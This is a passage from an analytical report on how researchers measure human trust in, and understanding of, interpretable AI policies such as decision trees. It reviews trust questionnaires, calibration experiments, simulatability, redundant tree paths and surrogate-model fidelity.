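Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor if people give nearly the same rating to a tree that crashes once a year and one that crashes once an hour. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions of a system, which for a tree could mean trusting one branch more than another.

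Experiments with small trees don't fit this definition of trust very well. Participants can see the whole tree and work out what it will do, so they can only be uncertain about whether its actions are good. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a complete understanding is impractical, but a tree with three tests is easy to understand completely. Participants are also not very vulnerable, since they lose nothing if a simulated car crashes.

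### One item or twelve?

The *ReShap* study asked participants for a single trust rating from 1 to 5, but the labels on the scale measure different things. Points 1 and 5 are about whether the participant would rely on the tree, which is an intention. Point 2 mentions finding the decisions unreliable, which is a belief, and point 3 is about whether the decisions made sense, which is closer to comprehension. Someone who thinks the tree plays well but would rather play the game themselves has no obvious rating to choose.

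The most widely used alternative is a 12-item questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) based it on people's judgements of words instead of theories, as reported in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped select 96 words related to trust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and 30 more compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers then grouped similar words and wrote a statement for each of 12 groups, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

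Nobody in these studies rated an actual system, and the researchers wrote that the scale still needed validation. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the researchers tested words, but the final items are statements, and it is unclear whether anyone tested those. Some of the word groups were also rather odd, such as the one represented by "The system is reliable", which included "friendship" and "love".

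Other researchers have since tested the scale. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) had 270 people read a short description of a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. In a second study of the same size, the systems differed in integrity instead of performance, and the gaps were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

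Having several items also allows researchers to check whether the answers agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation of r is roughly

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

McGrath and colleagues report an alpha of 0.94 or 0.95 for the 12 items. An alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation of about 0.57 between items, which is also a rough estimate of the reliability of one typical item. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a single item has a typical error of √(1 − 0.57), or about 0.66 points, compared with 0.24 for the full scale. These errors mostly cancel out in the average of 50 people, but they matter more if the researcher wants to know whether the people who trusted the tree were also the ones who predicted it well.

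A carefully chosen item would probably do better. McGrath and colleagues also tested a short form with three of the statements, on confidence, reliability and trust. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between statements. The statements are so close in meaning that each adds little to the others. But these figures come from samples in which some people read about a good system and others about a bad one, which makes answers to different items rise and fall together. Agreement between items could be lower in a study where everyone rates the same tree.

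*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, found that the original version of the 12-item scale is skewed toward positive ratings. An average above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system, although the bias should affect a comparison between two trees less. Jian and colleagues had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of how words related to trust were almost perfectly negatively correlated with ratings of how they related to distrust. But an experiment with 1,485 people didn't support a single factor (Scharowski and colleagues, *To Trust or Distrust AI*, 2025). McGrath and colleagues found two factors, corresponding roughly to trust and distrust, though they couldn't rule out that the split came from the negative wording of some items.

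Researchers who need a quick measure of trust often write their own item. McGrath and colleagues cite a review which found that custom measures were the most common kind, that many had only one item, and that this makes results hard to compare between studies. One item may still be enough to detect differences as large as those between the good and bad systems McGrath and colleagues described, but it is a poor choice for detecting a small difference between two layouts of the same tree.

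### Analysing ordered categories

The points on a Likert item are in order, but the distances between them are unknown. Moving from "undecided" to "general confidence" may be a smaller change than moving from there to "rely fully". Averaging the ratings treats all the steps as equal, and this can affect which tree has the higher trust score.

Suppose ten people rate each of two trees. Tree A gets five 2s and five 5s, and tree B gets four 3s and six 4s. B has a slightly higher average, 3.6 to 3.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others, each 5 should count as 6, and A leads by 4.0 to 3.6. A rank-based comparison shows no difference, because a randomly chosen rating of A is higher than a randomly chosen rating of B exactly half the time. None of these comparisons shows the main difference, which is that people are divided over tree A but not over tree B. For a single item,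 a paper should therefore report how many people chose each point.

Researchers who want a statistical test can compare ranks, for example with the Mann–Whitney test for two separate groups. They can also fit a regression made for ordered categories:

log(P(rating ≤ k) / P(rating > k)) = θₖ − β·x − uᵢ.

Here x is 1 for one tree and 0 for the other, β is the shift towards higher ratings, and uᵢ is how generously or harshly participant i rates in general. The model estimates a separate value θₖ for each boundary between categories, so the steps between ratings don't have to be equal. But it assumes that β is the same at every boundary, which would be wrong for trees A and B.

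Averages are easier to defend for a scale with many items. The total of 12 seven-point items can take 73 different values, compared with five for a single five-point item, and an oddity in one item has less influence on the result. McGrath and colleagues averaged the items and used t-tests. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the F-test, which compares averages across groups, can still work when ratings don't follow a bell curve. This doesn't solve the problem of unequal steps, which can make the averages mean very little even when the test compares them accurately.

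### People preferred one format and predicted better with another

Tambwekar and Gombolay report a highway-driving experiment that is probably the same as the one by Tambwekar and colleagues, since both used the same four formats and two opening videos and had 231 participants. All four formats described the same full tree of depth three. The tidied-up text, which they call modified text, had simpler wording and indentation than the basic text. The same policy controlled the car in both videos, one of which ended in a crash.

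The closing questionnaire had 16 items, adapted from a survey about online services. It measured usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust separately, which avoids the mixture in the *ReShap* item. The three trust items were "I trust this explainable agent", "This explainable agent is reliable" and "This explainable agent is trustworthy". A participant might take "explainable agent" to mean the car, the explanation or both. Someone could reasonably trust the explanation because it describes the car accurately, but distrust the car because of what the explanation shows about it.

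The main results for the formats were:

| Measure | Significant differences |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the explanation | Tree above modified text by 1.26 and above basic text by 1.14, out of four |
| Confidence-weighted score | Tree above modified text by 2.5, program above modified text by 1.4 |
| Perceived usefulness | Modified text above tree and program |
| Ease of use | Tree and both texts above program |
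| Intention to use | Modified text above program |
| Trust | None |

The tree therefore helped people predict the car more accurately than either text did, but they rated the modified text as more useful. The paper describes this as a trade-off between preference and performance. The preference for text was limited, since the results reported for ease of use and intention show no significant advantage over the tree. Participants had difficulty mainly with the program, which one of them called "functionally useless".

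The sizes of these effects are hard to compare because the researchers transformed some of the ratings before analysing them. Modified text scored 29.1 units higher than the tree on usefulness, but these units are not questionnaire points. Dividing each estimate by its standard error, and allowing for about 58 people per format, gives a rough common scale. On that scale, the tree's advantage over modified text in correct predictions was about 0.6 standard deviations, and its disadvantage in usefulness was about 0.4. These estimates ignore the other terms in the regressions, so they indicate only that both effects were moderate.

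#### Computing experience

The more computer science experience people had, the better they did with the tree or the program relative to the modified text. The ratings changed in a similar way. The modified text scored 47.6 units above the program on usefulness, and the estimated effect of experience on this gap was −19.7. If both numbers come from the same regression, with experience counted in steps on its four-point scale, the most experienced participants would have rated the program higher than the text.

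However, only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, which leaves 11 or 12 per format. Experience was also self-rated. The researchers asked, too, whether people preferred to learn visually or verbally, and this preference made no significant difference to any of the ratings or prediction measures.

#### Seeing the car crash

Participants who had seen the car reach the finish line had a more positive attitude than those who had seen it crash, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. Seeing the crash had no significant effect on ratings of usefulness, ease of use or intention, and it didn't change how well people predicted the car's actions. Attitude ratings can evidently change without a change in comprehension.

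The effect of the crash on trust is uncertain. An ordinary analysis found that the video mattered a great deal, but Tambwekar and Gombolay drew no firm conclusion because they report that the trust data failed a check for normality. Their table of these checks gives a p-value above 0.05 for trust, which would usually count as passing, and values below 0.05 for all the measures they did analyse by ordinary regression. Either the table has the results reversed or the crash affected trust more clearly than they conclude.

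The test behind the finding that format didn't affect trust has a similar problem. The paper names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two ratings from the same person, but each participant saw only one format. The similarly named rank-sum test would suit this design.

If format had no effect on trust, participants' trust may have been well calibrated. All four formats described the same policy, so the car was equally reliable in every group and deserved equal trust. But the same result would appear if people hadn't thought much about the car's reliability. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest that participants may not have felt immersed enough to consider what a crash would mean in real life. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't include a second, worse policy.

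### Two policies of different quality

An experiment by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, did include a worse policy. The policies were neural networks, not trees, but the method would work for either. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether people trust policies more appropriately after seeing critical states, meaning states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. They calculated this from Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. A state is critical if

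maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t,

or in other words, if the best action is better than an average one by more than a threshold t. On an empty road, slight steering differences hardly matter, so the state isn't critical.

The researchers trained one driving policy for 10,000 rounds and another for 3,000. The better one crashed on average once every 700 time steps and the worse one once every 640, but the worse one also failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty people from Mechanical Turk each judged both policies. A third saw ten critical states for each policy, a third saw random states, and a third saw a one-minute recording of each policy driving.

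Participants rated their trust and answered related questions on five-point scales. They also rated how likely they would be to take control from the policy in each of nine traffic situations, seven of them critical. Nobody drove, so the takeover ratings measured intention rather than behaviour.

People who had seen critical states tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did say they were more inclined to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001), while the other two groups showed no significant difference.

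The questions about taking control may have been more sensitive partly because they covered seven critical situations, while overall trust was measured with a single item. Each question was also about a specific situation, so participants could apply what they had noticed about the policy. A participant who has seen a car mishandle one kind of overtaking may find it hard to turn this observation into an overall rating.

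The result is still incomplete evidence of calibration. The main test combined all seven critical situations, although the worse policy failed in only some of them. Ideally, people would take over only in the situations where it failed. Participants who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy, so the demonstration made them more willing to rely on the worse one too.

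In an earlier experiment with the game Pong, Huang and colleagues gave 72 people invented sets of critical states with different kinds of error. When a set showed the paddle making a wrong move, people gave the policy much lower ratings for trust and for their willingness to deploy it. Ratings didn't fall significantly when a set left out a critical state or included a non-critical one. Participants seem to have noticed wrong moves more readily than missing states. Even after seeing correct behaviour in similar states, almost half said they would take control when the ball was about to arrive.

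### Letting the agent play for money

Participants in *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the system proposed a new policy that agreed better with the corrections but could be worse overall. The study measured reliance by having participants choose, at the end, whether they or the agent would play the next game, and their bonus depended on the score. Participants also rated the agent's skill compared with their own on a seven-point item.

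The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups. Three groups saw the old and new policies play side by side before accepting or rejecting each update. One group saw them on the board used for the corrections, one on a random board, and one on a board where the two policies' scores differed most. The control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

When an update made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, people who saw the most revealing board chose the better policy 72.7% of the time. People who saw the original board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is below chance. Yet the two groups were almost equally satisfied with the explanations, at 4.90 and 4.98, and the group with the original board gave significantly higher ratings on the item about seeing how their feedback had changed the agent. Those higher ratings were reasonable, because the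 original board does show the effect of the feedback, but it doesn't show whether the agent has improved in general.

Delegation was highest in the group that saw the most revealing boards. The difference was significant against the random-board group (p = 0.02) but only marginal against the original-board group (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078). These tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only differences in the predicted direction. Two-sided p-values would be about twice as large, so the evidence that the most revealing boards increased delegation is weak.

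A higher rate of delegation could just mean more overtrust, so it wouldn't by itself show better calibration. The more relevant finding is that, in the group with the most revealing boards, people who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The other groups showed no such gap.

Whether people delegated also depended on how well they thought they played. Average skill ratings were below 4 in every group, so participants generally considered the agent worse than themselves. Someone who plays better than even an excellent agent might sensibly refuse to delegate to it. To judge whether each choice was right, an experimenter would have to compare the agent's expected score with the participant's.

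### What ratings are useful for

The best reason to collect ratings is that people may refuse to use a model they understand. In Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment, one participant ignored the text explanation and relied on impressions from the video. A questionnaire can reveal that someone ignored an explanation, while an accuracy score would show only a wrong answer.

Ratings also predict what people say they will do. McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores, together with a few other measures, explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. Some of that may come from asking similar questions one after another, since someone who has just agreed that they can trust an assistant will probably also say they would follow its advice. McGrath and colleagues didn't measure behaviour but recommend doing so.

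Ratings are much weaker evidence of comprehension. The format that people predicted best wasn't the one they found most useful, and satisfied participants often failed to recognise a worse agent. The ratings of Silva and colleagues' cart-pole models came without accuracy scores, so they show that people liked the tree but not how well people understood it.

Better understanding can lower trust, since someone who reads a bad tree carefully should trust it less afterwards. If an experiment includes equal numbers of good and bad trees, perfect comprehension could raise half the ratings, lower the other half and leave the average unchanged.

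### What would calibrated ratings look like?

To test calibration, an experimenter needs at least one good tree and one bad tree that look equally easy to read. The small driving policy from the comparison of formats can serve as the sound tree, and a copy with its last two actions swapped as the faulty one:

| Situation | Sound tree | Faulty tree |
|---|---|---|
| No car close ahead | Keep lane | Keep lane |
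| Car close ahead, left lane free | Move left | Brake |
| Car close ahead, left lane occupied | Brake | Move left |

Both trees have two tests and three leaves, so participants should predict them with about the same accuracy and speed. But they should trust the faulty tree much less, because it steers into occupied lanes.

Some participants should rate the policies without seeing a tree, perhaps after a video in which no other car comes close. Invented averages on a five-point item might then be:

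| What participants saw | Sound policy | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Video and tree | 4.4 | 1.8 |

Seeing the tree increased the difference between people's trust ratings for the two policies from 0.1 points (3.5 − 3.4) to 2.6 points (4.4 − 1.8). This 2.5-point increase measures how much the tree helped people tell the policies apart. Averaged over both policies, however, seeing the tree reduced trust from 3.45 to 3.1. If a paper reported only this average, the tree would look like a failed explanation even though it was very useful.

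If people rated the sound policy 4.4 and the faulty one 4.2 with the tree in view, they would be overtrusting the faulty policy. If they gave ratings of 1.9 and 1.7, they would be distrusting the sound one. Ratings of 3.3 and 2.9 would show poor resolution, meaning that people noticed a difference but responded to it weakly. This test wouldn't work with anonymous features like those in the Ms. Pac-Man tree, because a reader can't tell that "action 7" is dangerous when "feature 13" is high.

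Even the ideal pattern shows only that people rated the policies in the right order and far apart. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular reliability, so it can't be exactly right or wrong. To test calibration more strictly, the experimenter can ask for an estimate, such as how many of the next 100 situations the policy will handle safely. Suppose three policies handle 95, 80 and 60 situations safely, and participants on average estimate 90, 85 and 80. The estimates are in the right order and only about 7 too high on average. But they differ by at most 10, while the real figures differ by up to 35, and the estimate for the least reliable policy is 20 too high.

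Asking about particular situations tests calibration within a single tree. Participants who understand the faulty tree should want to take control when a car is close ahead and the left lane is occupied, but not on an empty road, where both trees keep the lane. Someone who takes control of the faulty car in every situation has noticed that something is wrong but not which branch is dangerous.

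## Does correct prediction show understanding?

The strongest objection to treating prediction accuracy as evidence of understanding is that people with the tree on screen can follow its instructions without learning anything about the policy. Someone who knows nothing about LunarLander could score 100% on questions about its tree just by comparing numbers, and so could a very short computer program.

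The faulty driving tree described earlier is an extreme case. It moves left when a car is close ahead and the left lane is occupied. A participant who traces the path will predict this correctly, perhaps without noticing that the move causes a collision.

The reply is that simulatability means being able to follow the computation. Lipton required only that a person be able to step through the calculation in reasonable time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines the term as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. The clerk meets both definitions, because he can step through the tree and predict its output.

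A person can also check a single decision just by following the computation. Suppose a lender publishes its decision tree and rejects an applicant. If the applicant traces their details to a leaf labelled "approve", they have shown that the lender didn't apply its tree. They don't need to know how the tree treats anyone else. An investigator could check a crashed car's recorded states against its policy in the same way.

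However, researchers often want to conclude that people who predict a model correctly also understand it. Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they think the ability to predict a model's outputs on new inputs indicates that a person understands why it produces them. This inference is reasonable if people had to work out the model's behaviour themselves, but much less so if they could see every step. In the animal survey, for instance, respondents classified animals almost perfectly but did much worse when they had to find an unusual property of a class, which required looking at more than one path through the tree.

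### Three tests, two conditions

The LunarLander path from the start of this report shows what a person can miss while tracing correctly. The tree tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, whether the angular velocity is at most 0.02, and whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. Any number that is at most −0.1 is also at most −0.05, so a craft that passes the last test must have passed the first. The path comes down to two conditions:

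vertical velocity ≤ −0.1 and angular velocity ≤ 0.02.

Someone tracing the tree doesn't need to notice this, because they can answer each test without remembering the others. Someone who does notice it can describe the agent's behaviour in one sentence: it fires the main engine if the craft is falling at 0.1 or faster and its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

The test at −0.05 is redundant only in the description of this leaf. It is the root of the tree, and it sends craft that are rising or barely falling to a different branch.

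In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) merge repeated tests of the same feature on a path by keeping only the values that pass all of them. They then check whether any feature on the path is redundant, meaning that the path's conditions on the other features guarantee the same output whatever value that feature takes.

A reader who traces one decision also has to follow the other branch to learn whether the angular velocity is redundant in this sense. If a craft falling at 0.1 or faster would also reach "fire main engine" when its angular velocity is above 0.02, then the vertical velocity alone determines the action.

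### A five-test path with two reasons

Izza and colleagues give a clearer example from a tree for tic-tac-toe boards. The tool that produced it is designed to find small, accurate trees that are interpretable. Each test checks whether X occupies a particular square, and each leaf outputs 0 or 1. On one path that ends in 1, X is not in the middle, not in the top left, in the bottom right, not in the bottom left, and in the top right.

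Only two of those five facts matter. If X holds both right-hand corners, the output is 1 whatever the other three squares contain. A reader can confirm this by looking at the three leaves that output 0:

| What a board must look like to reach an output of 0 | Which corner rules it out |
|---|---|
| No X in the middle, top left or bottom right | Bottom right |
| No X in the middle or top left, X in the bottom right, no X in the bottom left or top right | Top right |
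| No X in the middle, X in the top left, no X in the bottom left or top right | Top right |

A board with X in both right-hand corners can't reach any of them.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes an algorithm that removes one condition from a path and checks whether every leaf with a different output still conflicts with at least one of the remaining conditions. If so, the removed condition is unnecessary. The running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size, so software could easily print the shortened path next to the full one.

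A path can test many more facts than are needed to justify the decision, and the gap can be much wider than five to two. The invented policy from the comparison of formats returns "yes" if A and B are true or if C and D are true. When A is true, B is false, and C and D are both true, its tree runs four tests, although C and D are enough. Adding a third pair, E and F, lengthens the longest path to six tests if the tree checks the pairs in turn, but two facts are still enough for a "yes". Izza and colleagues prove that this gap has no limit, even for trees that are as small as possible for the function they compute.

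Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable. This seems too strong for prediction tasks, because redundant tests make the path longer but don't stop anyone from reaching the right leaf. But the conclusion has some force against the idea that tracing a path tells the reader why the tree gave its answer. They point out that a doctor who reads a path with unnecessary conditions may be distracted from the symptoms that are crucial to the diagnosis.

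### Which changes would matter?

Researchers can make the task harder for a clerk by asking a counterfactual question. On the tic-tac-toe path, for example, they could ask which of the five squares would change the output if that square alone were different. A participant can work this out by retracing the tree once for each square:

| Square changed | Tests on the new path | New output |
|---|---|---|
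| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Top left | 4 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 1 |
| Top right | 5 | 0 |

This takes 17 tests. Someone who has noticed that the two right-hand corners guarantee an output of 1 can dismiss the other three squares immediately and retrace only two paths, which takes eight tests in total. The animal survey's pilot estimated roughly four seconds per test, so the first method would take about 68 seconds and the second about 32. Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two participants, but response time might.

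Even the second participant has to retrace two paths, because knowing what guarantees an output is different from knowing what would change it. If X loses a corner, another route might still lead to 1. Participants in Hase and Bansal's study faced this problem with a neural network that judged film reviews. One type of explanation, called Anchor, gives conditions under which the network will very probably keep the same output. For one positive review, the condition was that it contained the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the output when "teary" replaced "bittersweet", which the explanation didn't cover. The right answer was "negative", and only 7 of 13 responses were correct across all the types of explanation in the study.

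Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a counterfactual task that asks people how to change an input. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an input that had already been changed and asked for the new output. This version is easier to score and works well for a neural network, but for a tree that stays on screen, it is no harder than any other tracing question. The task requires following more than one path only if participants have to search for the change themselves, as they did in *Rules or Weights?*

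### Taking the explanation off the screen

Another option is to let people study the model and then remove it before the questions begin. Hase and Bansal did something similar in their forward-simulation test. Participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. Next, they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They couldn't consult the examples while predicting. The new inputs came without explanations because many explanations reveal the output. For example, LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum, shows the output that the sum predicts.

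The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took the test twice with different material, and the study collected 2,166 responses. In the forward test, none of the five types of explanation improved accuracy significantly. LIME had the largest estimated effect, 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

In the counterfactual test, explanations that compared the input with a similar known case, called a prototype, raised accuracy by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Their estimated effect in the forward test was −2.6 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input, as they could in the counterfactual test.

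Relying much on any one of these effects would be unwise. The paper's two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and two of them have p-values below 0.05. If no explanation had any effect, we would still expect about one such result by chance. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because their margins of error are wide.

Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said that it was hard to remember what they had learned, and the same problem would arise with a decision tree. A person can understand a tree well and still forget whether a threshold was 0.56 or 0.72. Someone with a good memory could memorize a small tree and trace it in their head, which would still be clerical work, but this becomes less practical as the tree grows. Remembering "X holds both right-hand corners" is much easier than remembering five tests and their order, so people who have simplified the tree should have an advantage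 once they can no longer see it.

### Predicting well and describing the wrong rule

People who understand a model should perhaps be able to say what it does. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* compared participants' predictions with their written descriptions of the rule, though its main aim was to test how accurate an explanation has to be. The researchers preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data.

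The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree. They saw wavy lines on unlabelled axes, and a simulated AI sorted each line into Class A or Class B. The rule was that Class A lines had a peak added somewhere and Class B lines had a valley. The added peak or valley covered 15% of the line and was hard to spot because the rest of the line rose and fell at random by similar amounts.

A heat map on each line showed where the AI had supposedly looked. For one group, it covered the peak or valley exactly, apart from some noise to make it look realistic. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped with the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Even an accurate heat map only showed people where to look, so they still had to discover that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

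Participants made 20 practice predictions, each followed by the AI's answer, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. They then described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI was using. Guessing would give an average of 50%. The results were:

| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
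| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, and it was also lower at 70% than at 85%. The 6.6-point drop from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, because the true change could plausibly have been anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more (two extra mistakes in 20) between 70% and 55%. They think there is a threshold between 100% and 70% below which the heat map is not much use.

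In the group with accurate heat maps, some people scored very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. Less accurate heat maps mainly reduced the number of high scorers, and at 70% and 55% overlap nobody scored above 75%.

#### The people who got it right for unclear reasons

With fully accurate heat maps, 23 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly. Twelve of them described the right rule, nine described a wrong one, and two gave no pattern or mentioned only the heat map. A person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 16 or more, so a group of 51 guessers would produce about 0.3 such scores on average. The 11 high scorers who didn't describe the right rule had almost certainly learned something they didn't write down.

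They may have known the rule without being able to put it into words. Many people can recognise a shape without describing it well, and someone who wrote about an upward trend may have been looking at the rising side of a peak. The coding was also imperfect. Two coders sorted the answers independently and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussing the rest. The researchers planned the accuracy comparisons in advance but treat this comparison as exploratory.

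Of the 14 people in this group who described the right rule, 12 scored at least 80%. At 85% overlap, only 8 of the 17 who described it did. This could be because a brief mention of "peaks" was enough to count as correct. Some of them may also have known the rule but not always been able to apply it, because the heat map pointed partly at the wrong place.

People's opinion of their own understanding was a poor guide to their accuracy. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, although both groups predicted little better than chance. With accurate heat maps, 59% agreed.

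It is hard to say how far these results apply to decision trees, because the participants never saw the rule they were tested on. They had to infer it, so a high score was better evidence of learning than it would be with a tree on screen. Even so, half of the best predictors failed to state the rule. When people can see the whole tree, good predictions without a good description should be at least as common.

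If participants can see the tree when they are asked for its rule, they can copy it. For the LunarLander leaf, they would copy three conditions, although two are enough. Asking for the shortest correct description would favour people who noticed this. The answers are also easier to mark than descriptions of wavy lines, because the experimenter can turn each one into a small program and count the states in which it gives the same action as the tree.

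### Finding the model's mistakes

Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily make people better at noticing when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested the two abilities separately. Participants used models that estimated New York apartment prices as a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the apartment's features and the model's estimate.

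People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow the model more closely when doing so would have improved their own price estimates. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who couldn't see the weights. The researchers attribute this to information overload, because the weights gave participants more to look at and they paid less attention to how unusual the apartment was.

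These models were formulas, so the result might not apply to trees. Still, tracing a path also takes attention, and a participant busy comparing negative decimals may not consider whether the action makes sense.

For trees, an experimenter could test this by showing people the sound and faulty driving trees and asking whether the car ever does something dangerous. To answer, participants have to look at every leaf rather than trace one path, work out which situations lead there, and compare the action with what a careful driver would do. Someone who calls every tree dangerous will catch every faulty one, so the study should include the sound tree and the score should count false alarms as well as mistakes found.

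This task measures knowledge of driving as well as understanding of the tree, so a person who can't drive might fail it for that reason alone. Like the calibration test, it needs features with meaningful names.

### From the tree to the network

A person may understand a surrogate tree thoroughly and still be wrong about the network it imitates. Qian and colleagues report that their LunarLander tree, trained on a DQN network, gives the network's action in 78% of states. If a participant gave the tree's action in 95% of the same states, they would match the network in 73% to 83% of them.

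Those two percentages limit the answer but don't determine it. In 100 states, the participant's prediction differs from the tree's action in five, and the tree's action differs from the network's in 22.

In the worst case, the participant mispredicts the tree in five states where the tree matches the network, and predicts the tree correctly in the 22 states where it differs from the network. The participant's predictions then differ from the network's actions in 27 states and match them in 73.

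In the best case, all five misreadings fall among the 22 states where the tree's action differs from the network's, and the participant happens to choose the network's action each time. The participant then matches the network in 83 states, the 78 where the tree matches it plus these five.

In general, if a is the participant's accuracy on the tree, f is the tree's fidelity and m is the share of states in which the participant matches the network, then

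max(0, a + f − 1) ≤ m ≤ 1 − |a − f|.

The lower limit holds because the participant matches the network in every state where they match the tree and the tree matches the network. The upper limit holds because the participant can match the network in only two ways. They can predict the tree correctly where it agrees with the network, which happens in at most 78 states here, or predict the tree incorrectly where it disagrees with the network, which happens in at most five.

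If misreadings are unrelated to the tree's errors, the result is close to the lower limit. The participant and the tree are both right in 0.95 × 0.78 = 74.1% of states. In another 0.05 × 0.22 = 1.1%, the participant misreads the tree and the tree differs from the network. LunarLander has four actions, so a random misreading would match the network's action in about a third of these states, which adds 0.4 points for a total of about 74.5%.

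A person can match the network in more than 78% of states only by misreading the tree where it differs from the network, or by using other knowledge. Reading the tree more accurately therefore can't make up for a tree that copies the network poorly.

The limits apply only if both percentages come from the same mix of states. They would not apply, for example, if a participant scored 95% on questions spread evenly over the leaves but the researchers measured fidelity on the states that the network visits. An experimenter who has the raw answers doesn't need the limits, because they can look up the network's action for each question and count the matches.

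Showing people a shortened tree adds another source of disagreement. The 78.0% fidelity is for the full LunarLander tree, not the shortened one in print. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the two trees give different actions in 10% of states. A participant who matches the short tree in 95% of states could then differ from the network in as few as 22 − 10 − 5 = 7% of states or as many as 5 + 10 + 22 = 37%. That participant would match the network in between 63% and 93% of states, compared with 73–83% for someone who matches the full tree in 95%.

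### A closer copy that plays worse

Fidelity counts every state equally, so it can be a poor guide to how the surrogate behaves over a whole game. Qian and colleagues compared the reward that each surrogate collected with the reward of the network it imitated:

| Game | Network trained with | Tree's reward | Logistic regression's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | Almost 100% | 74.1% |
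| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | Almost 100% | 87.1% |
| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |

The tree did better in four of the seven cases and logistic regression in three. The last row is the LunarLander case from the opening section, where the tree copied the network more closely than logistic regression did (78.0% fidelity against 73.0%) but earned much less reward. The network was one of the weaker agents, so logistic regression may have earned more reward by departing from it.

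A tree that differs from the network in 22% of states would choose a different action about 66 times in a flight of 300 decisions. Many of these differences might be harmless, such as firing a side engine briefly while the craft is still high up. Failing to fire the main engine just above the ground could ruin the landing, but it lowers fidelity by the same amount as a harmless difference.

Errors can also build on one another. Once the tree chooses differently from the network, the craft may drift into positions the network never reached, so the tree had no training examples of them. A fidelity score based on the network's own flights doesn't cover those positions.

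Qian and colleagues treat reward as their main measure for this reason and use fidelity only as a secondary check. Neither measure shows whether a reader can rely on the tree to understand the network. A person who had mastered the DQN tree would predict the network's next action correctly about four times in five, but would be badly wrong about how well the network flies. Someone who had mastered the logistic regression would predict fewer actions correctly and would think the network flies much better than it does.

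## Can a computed score replace participants?

A computer can calculate fidelity and reward in minutes, but measuring how well people read a tree requires participants. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, paid participants $3.50 each to work through three small models. Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies for a single paper. Having ten people read each policy, at $3.50 per person per policy, would cost about $1.4 million.

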